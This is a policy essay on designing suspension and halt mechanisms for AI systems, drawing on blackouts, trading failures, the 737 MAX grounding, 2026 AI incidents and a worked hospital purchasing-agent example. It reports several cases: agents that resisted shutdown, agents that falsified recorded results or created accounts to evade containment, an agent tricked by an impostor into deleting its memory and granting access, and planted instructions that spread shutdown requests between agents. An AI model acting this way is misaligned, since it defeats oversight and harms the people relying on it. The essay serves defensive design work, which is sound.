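Governments have begun to plan for losing control of an AI system, but not in much detail. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life.

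RAND's 2025 study of preparedness found that developers and governments lack a common framework for analyzing a loss of control and do not agree on the best warning signs. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Its recommendations address the early steps toward breakdown. Governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, which should shorten arguments about the evidence. Developers would write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. Governments would consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems. FirstEnergy's experience supports the emphasis on rehearsal. Its operators had the authority to shed load, but its procedures had not prepared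 them to recognize that sort of emergency.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. No response can succeed in the impossible cases, so people can only help beforehand, by limiting what an AI system could attack.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how officials might behave in such a crisis. They ran the same two-hour exercise four times with different groups. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced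 the attack to AI agents that were out of control and spreading around the world.

All four groups got stuck on who was responsible, because the two main possibilities called for incompatible responses. If China had launched the attack, participants wanted to prepare for a conflict near Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to contain them. A government that guessed wrong could alienate the country whose cooperation it needed most. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

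Participants doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines selectively, because it did not know which ones were vulnerable and it would need help from many companies, some foreign. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telecommunications network, so officials would need another way to reach companies, allies and the public.

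The exercise is useful evidence about how officials might reason, but not about what AI can do. The designers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide, and nobody could check whether the participants' plans would have worked. A separate simulation left a similar impression. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes an attendee, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible.

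### Whether service failure becomes social breakdown

In two of the four RAND exercises, participants worried about how the public would react. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that the agents could use. Others objected that people would need those machines to end the crisis. Smith and colleagues report that the participants in neither exercise reached agreement, though both groups thought clear public messages would be essential.

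Fear of panic may be exaggerated. Since the 1950s, sociologists studying disasters have mostly found that survivors rescue their neighbors, share supplies and behave sensibly. Looting is uncommon after natural disasters in rich countries. New York stayed largely calm during the 2003 blackout.

On July 13, 1977, lightning strikes led to a blackout in New York City that lasted about a day. It was a kind of failed halt, because a regional dispatcher had urged the city's utility to shed load by cutting power to some customers, and the utility's operator delayed. During the night, people looted or damaged some 1,600 stores and set about 1,000 fires, and the police made more than 3,000 arrests.

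Both blackouts hit New York in summer, so the loss of power alone cannot explain the difference. The 1977 blackout began after dark, during a heat wave, in a city with high unemployment and a nearly bankrupt government. The 2003 blackout began on a weekday afternoon, less than two years after the September 11 attacks. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that the condition of a society before an outage matters a great deal. Even in 1977, most New Yorkers did not loot, and order returned when the power came back.

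Trust in government is one condition that researchers have tried to measure. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found that those where people trusted their government and one another more tended to have fewer COVID-19 infections. This is a correlation, and a government that performs well may earn trust and also prevent infections by other means. Still, distrust could prolong an emergency. Suppose a damaged grid can meet only 80 percent of normal demand, and officials ask everyone to use 30 percent less. Supply is sufficient if at least two thirds of users comply. If only half do, demand falls only to 85 percent, and the utility has to impose rolling blackouts, which may convince more people that the officials don't know what they are doing.

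An AI system out of control would test trust in ways that a storm doesn't. People can see when a storm has passed, but officials could not easily prove that they had removed every copy of a system. If they announced that the danger was over and a second failure followed, their next announcement would be harder to believe. The system might also send convincing false instructions in officials' names. Nobody has observed either effect on a large scale, and the research on cooperative behavior comes mostly from disasters that ended within days or weeks, with help arriving from outside.

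To threaten a society's survival, a breakdown would also have to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that neither widespread service failure nor a failure to recover within some fixed period establishes an existential catastrophe. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain what would keep people from restoring services or surviving without them. One possible explanation is an AI system that kept attacking repairs, so the ability to halt it would remain valuable even after a first attempt had failed.

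## What the cases require of a suspension mechanism

Nobody has yet had to halt an AI system that kept attacking repairs, so the requirements for a suspension mechanism must come from halts that people have attempted. The table adds one case to the earlier ones. In March 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

| Case | What triggered the halt | Who had authority | How long it took | What kept running | How operation resumed |
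|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Nobody recognized the need to cut demand | FirstEnergy's operators | It never happened | The overloaded lines | Some areas waited four days for power |
| Flash Crash pause, 2010 | A sudden cascade in E-Mini prices | The exchange, under a preset rule | No human delay | The fund company's selling program | Automatically, after five seconds |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff saw huge positions in one account | Knight's staff, who had no procedure | About 45 minutes | The router, while staff looked for the fault | Knight first had to deal with billions of dollars of unwanted positions |
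| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | A locomotive fire | Firefighters, on the railway's instructions | The same evening | Nothing, so the brakes lost their air supply | The train rolled away |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | A second crash, before any finding of cause | Each aviation regulator | March 11 (China) to March 13 (US) | Flights in the air, until they landed | In the US from November 2020, after required corrections |
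| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | A reported way around Fable's safeguards | Commerce Department | 4 hours 38 minutes from the formal letter | Any use inside Anthropic that the order allowed | In stages, from June 26 to July 1 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Linked security alerts | Hugging Face, over its own systems | Four days from the first recorded action | The agents, inside OpenAI | After staff rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
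| OpenAI, July 2026 | An alert about internal accounts | OpenAI | 5½ hours to begin, ten days to reach the last model version | Accounts and files the agents had left | Slowly, with the largest training run still on hold in late August |

The long delays all happened because people needed time to notice the problem, agree about it and find everything that had to stop, not because they lacked a switch. Knight could have disconnected its router at 9:31, and FirstEnergy could have cut off power to customers in Cleveland.

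### Four questions about any halt

Perez asks four questions about a halt: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The cases went wrong on different questions. Hugging Face could stop only what happened on its own machines. Knight's staff had no guidance on who should disconnect a faulty system or when. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the evidence. In 2003, the nuclear plant operator kept phoning FirstEnergy but could only warn people who did not believe the problem was theirs.

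AI law is especially weak on the last question. Hospitals and banks often see an AI system's failures before its developer does, but they cannot inspect the model. Airlines don't build their aircraft either, but they employ engineers who can challenge the manufacturer. Under the EU's AI Act, an organization that discovers a serious incident while using a high-risk system must tell the provider first and then the authorities. Perez would require the organization to tell both at once, and the authorities to give a decision with reasons by a deadline.

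### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

The eight cases were chosen for their interest, so they cannot show what usually happens. Perez's study of AI incidents is better evidence of that. He used 80 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near misses, to develop his coding rules. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the other 1,400 independently from the same reports. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. A stop counted only if it interrupted the system before the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but that was too late to count as a stop.

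Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 remaining incidents, or 80 percent. The 241 stops break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

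The built-in cutoff that most people imagine when they hear "kill switch" was therefore the rarest kind of stop.

Autonomous agents account for 120 of the incidents. Something stopped them 32 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for tools that do not act by themselves. In about 82 incidents, nothing stopped the agent. In 35 of these, a stop was possible but did not exist, and 30 of the 35 lacked the technology. This is good evidence that agents need better mechanisms, though only 6 of those 30 involved software agents and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. But in the other 47 or so, somebody had a way to stop the agent and did not use it.

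The finding that most systems went unstopped holds up fairly well. If Perez had resolved the disputed cases the other way, the figure would have been 86 percent, and among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically it was 83 percent. The finer distinctions are less reliable. The models agreed about what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but about whether a stop had been available only 60 percent of the time. Those rates correspond to 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Perez settled disagreements with rules he had registered in advance and judged many of the hard cases himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, and changed 5. The count of 47 unused stops depends on the distinction on which the models agreed least, so it could easily be off by ten or more.

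### Independence, speed and coverage

A halt should work whatever the system does, so it must be independent of the system. The attack on the Saudi plant's safety controllers is one reason. Another comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), in which researchers tried to manipulate a group of agents that had email and chat accounts. Under pressure from a researcher, an agent called Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone else wrote to it. It had no way to mute its messages or halt its own processing, so it could not have stopped responding.

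A suspension mechanism cannot rely on firmer instructions to the model. Perez cites an experiment on thirteen models in which most became more likely to resist shutdown when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends shutdown controls that run outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot alter.

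Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, which shows why a halt must be fast. People can also delay the harm. Perez would have the law require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. If an agent places six orders a minute and each waits 30 minutes before going to the supplier, staff who halt the agent after 20 minutes can cancel all 120 orders. If they halt it after 50 minutes, 120 orders have gone out, but they can still cancel the latest 180. Delays have drawbacks, and Perez would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

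OpenAI's main difficulty in July was coverage, as it kept finding more things that it had to stop. Perez adds that the agents' shared message store was also a place to intervene, and that none of the laws he surveyed covers it. For systems on unknown machines, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) puts finding the hardware first on its list of emergency measures.

Limiting how far an agent can delegate makes it easier to find every agent that must be stopped. If each agent may create three others and delegation can go two levels deep, there are at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents to stop. At five levels there could be 364. Anthropic's platform for managed agents already limits both the depth of delegation and the number of agents running at once, according to Bengio and colleagues.

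Coverage also depends on other companies. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but participation was voluntary. A participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." Perez therefore wants everyone whose help would be needed to halt an agent to agree to a binding plan before the agent is used.

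A suspension mechanism can cover every copy of a system without destroying them all. Gruetzemacher would let a system survive in a contained state, as long as it can no longer operate freely by the time recovery begins. Covering every copy is not always enough, because people or other programs may already have acted on the system's output, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out.

### A safe state that lasts

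Lac-Mégantic showed that a safe state has to last as long as the halt might. For an agent, what counts as a safe state also depends on the job. An agent that drafts reports is safe when it stops, but one stopped halfway through changing a database may leave the data in a worse condition than before it started or after it would have finished.

The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state", so designers have to define one for each task. They also have to plan how the system will resume. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that suddenly disconnecting a data center can raise the local grid's frequency and voltage, and that reconnecting it quickly can lower them. Operators should therefore bring a large site back in steps, even after a safe shutdown.

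### Orders that an impostor cannot give

Ash was also the agent that shut itself down for a stranger. When another researcher asked for sensitive information, Ash refused and said that such requests had to go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match Chris's and refused again.

The researcher next opened a private channel under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation that had given it reason to be suspicious. It judged the request by the display name and tone, and began to shut down. On the researcher's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of interactions with people, then accepted a new name and gave the researcher administrative access.

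Giving Ash its owner's permanent ID would have helped on that chat service, but Shapira and colleagues warn that other services may have no such ID. They consider an agent vulnerable if it relies on how people present themselves rather than on cryptographic or multi-factor authentication. Their tests show that this vulnerability can be exploited but don't measure how often that happens.

Illegitimate halt requests can also come from other agents. In another test, a researcher planted instructions in a document that Ash treated as its rules, and Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down. An agent should therefore not accept a halt order just because another agent passes it on.

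Perez would verify both who sent an order and whether that sender has the right to order that particular measure. A pharmacist, for example, might be allowed to pause purchasing but not to delete the agent's memory. Both checks have to happen outside the agent, because an agent that decides which orders are valid can also decide to ignore one.

### Evidence, testing and confirmation

Ash's case also shows how a halt can put evidence at risk, since the false shutdown order came with an order to delete the files. If anyone can combine a halt with deletion, records are easy to destroy. Agents can also describe their own records misleadingly. Ash told one researcher that a record was gone, but it had only removed the names from its files and could still see them in the current conversation. The July agents falsified some recorded results. Perez recommends keeping essential records where the agent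 cannot reach them and testing that people can restore them.

Tests have to be able to fail, which the hand-brake test at Lac-Mégantic could not. A company could make a similar mistake by testing its agent's off switch on a server where automatic restart is disabled. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for written plans that testers can rehearse, covering short, medium-term and permanent shutdowns as well as switching off single functions. Each plan records the reason for the shutdown, its priority, who carries it out and how to make up for the lost service. Frequent tests can improve reliability more than adding a second switch, as in chemical plants.

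Confirmation matters to the person who orders the halt as well as to investigators. Like the passengers at Holland Park, an operator who gets no response may do something drastic, such as ordering a broader halt than necessary.

At large installations, outsiders can get some evidence of whether the chips are off without access to the software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring a data center's power use, provided inspectors know about its generators, and possibly using thermal imaging. If only some of the chips are off, inspectors may need cameras or a visit. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers would make inspection easier and reduce the harm from a power cut.

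Checks that show chips are idle cannot show that nobody has kept a copy of the weights. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built without users' proper consent. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because outsiders cannot easily confirm a deletion.

### Conditions for restarting

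The 737 MAX grounding is the best model for a restart. The American order had no end date. Regulators made the aircraft's return depend on a software change, new pilot training and a fresh review of the design, rather than on finishing the accident investigation. They lifted the ban only after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez finds no counterpart to this sequence in AI law.

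Before OpenAI's first restart in July, by contrast, staff fixed the weakness they had found without asking why the agents were attacking that part. They resumed the tests within two days, and agents soon found another weakness. A restart condition should cover the cause of the halt, and someone other than the team that wants the system back should check that the condition has been met.

A restart condition also needs a deadline for review and someone responsible for it. Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and that officials specify in each order who may certify a return to service. Expiry protects companies from forgotten or vindictive orders. But if officials miss the date, a dangerous system could be restarted by default, so for the most serious cases it would be safer to require a prompt decision than to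 let the order lapse.

### Where the properties conflict

Verifying a caller's identity before pausing an agent gives the agent time to keep acting. If the check takes ten minutes and the agent places six orders a minute, it will place 60 more orders before the check is finished. The mechanism should therefore pause the agent first and check afterwards, which is reasonable only if the pause is narrow and easy to reverse. A false call then stops purchasing for ten minutes. Termination, deletion and restarting can wait for full authentication because they are less urgent than a pause and more harmful if done by mistake.

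The same division allows wide access while limiting misuse. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button because the person who sees the danger may be a stranger. Perez applies this to an agent-controlled oven that overheats when the only person at home is a child with no account, so the oven needs a manual control that requires no password. A hospital could similarly let every employee pause a software agent but let only a few people do anything more. Someone could still abuse the pause. Pausing the agent for ten minutes in every hour would take away a sixth of its working time, so the system should record who pauses it and let managers withdraw the right.

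Making the stop mechanism independent of the agent can make it harder to reach a safe state. The agent can tell exactly where it stopped in the half-finished database, which an external switch cannot detect, but the agent may not be trustworthy. Industrial machines with a category 1 stop face a similar problem, and the same solution works here. The agent gets a short time to finish or undo its current step, and then an external timer cuts it off whether or not it has finished. If the agent may be hostile, even that short time is too long, and people have to accept that the halt may leave work unfinished.

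Preserving evidence can also slow containment, which is another reason to cut a server's network connections before its power.

### Graduated responses

Many of these conflicts ease when the operator can do more than let the agent run or kill it. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options, from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating, and finally terminating it. Operators can also redirect an agent without ending its task. An IBM framework first limits how often the agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and keeps an irreversible kill switch for critical cases.

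Even the mildest step, slowing the agent, can limit what it does while staff investigate. If staff need 30 minutes to check an alert, an agent placing six orders a minute will place 180 in that time, but only 30 if it is slowed to one a minute. Some developers also group an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, which reduces the harm from a late halt.

To choose a step, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, which measure or combination of measures would end it with the least disruption, how to reach whoever controls it, and how to verify the result. These questions are easy to answer when a criminal uses a commercial model through an ordinary account, which the provider can block. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad measures and much more coordination. On July 13, Hugging Face could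 not even determine where its incident came from.

A gradual response has a serious weakness against a system that is trying to avoid a halt, because each mild step warns it of the next. Bengio and colleagues say their recommendations for agents address compromise, misuse and malfunction, but not an agent that works as engineered and effectively pursues misaligned goals. When an agent falsifies logs or creates accounts for itself, operators should skip the early steps and isolate it.

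### Suspending the hospital's purchasing agent

The hospital group's agent, which confused boxes with single units, shows no sign of hostility. Its unfinished business is forty orders, twelve payments due in the evening, two delegated subtasks and a stock database with 600 entries recoded. The group can suspend it in eight steps:

1. **Block new actions.** If all the agent's requests pass through one gateway, staff can set it to refuse every order, payment and database change. The pharmacist who noticed the error should be able to do this without permission. Someone also phones the bank, because the payments have a deadline.
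2. **Revoke credentials.** This keeps the agent out if it has another route around the gateway. Staff need their own logins to the same accounts, or they will be unable to cancel anything.
3. **Stop the subtasks.** Staff use the log of delegated work to find and halt the agents handling the price comparison and the delivery schedule, along with any agents those two have created.
4. **Save the state and logs.** Staff copy them to storage the agent could never reach, turn off automatic restart and only then shut down the program.
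5. **Reconcile pending work.** Staff compare the log with what the suppliers and the bank have actually received.
6. **Switch to the fallback.** Buyers place the most urgent orders by hand, from a list prepared in advance.
7. **Confirm the halt.** Staff check that the revoked credentials no longer work, and the bank and suppliers confirm that nothing new is arriving.
8. **Decide whether to resume.** A manager named in advance makes this decision.

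The first three steps should take minutes, because each stops further harm. The fifth could take days. Bengio and colleagues list similar tasks for retiring an agent permanently, including revoking credentials, ending subagents and background tasks, and preserving audit evidence. They also list releasing the agent's cloud resources, but in a suspension that has to wait until staff have copied everything they need.

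Cancelling all forty orders would be a mistake. If a box holds 50 pairs of gloves, an order for 200 pairs may have gone out as 200 boxes, which is 10,000 pairs. An order for 200 boxes may have gone out as 200 pairs, which is four boxes. Over-ordering wastes money, but under-ordering could leave a ward without gloves, so staff should correct the orders that were too small first. They also have to restore the 600 database entries, and re-enter any deliveries recorded since the backup, before the buyers rely on the stock figures. If a ward needs something before then, someone has to count the shelves.

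The steps will overlap. Someone may have to start urgent buying by hand while others are still tracing the subtasks, and the bank may need an answer before anyone has read the log. The order matters most where one step can spoil another. Shutting down the server before copying the log could destroy the list of orders, and buying from the half-converted database could repeat the original mistake.

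When the group considers resuming, it can restart the agent from an approved state that predates the error, correct the instructions and have it redo the forty orders without sending them. If those are right, the agent can propose real orders for buyers to approve. Forty correct orders are weak evidence, because an agent that still got 2 percent of its orders wrong would get all forty right about 45 percent of the time. It would get 149 in a row right only about 5 percent of the time.

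The buyers have to keep reading the orders they approve, but Bengio and colleagues report that people who see many confirmation requests start accepting them without scrutiny. The group could include a few deliberately wrong orders to see whether the buyers catch them. When it lifts the approval requirement, it could start with cheap, returnable supplies. If nobody can explain why the agent confused boxes with units, the manager should keep it suspended or terminate it.
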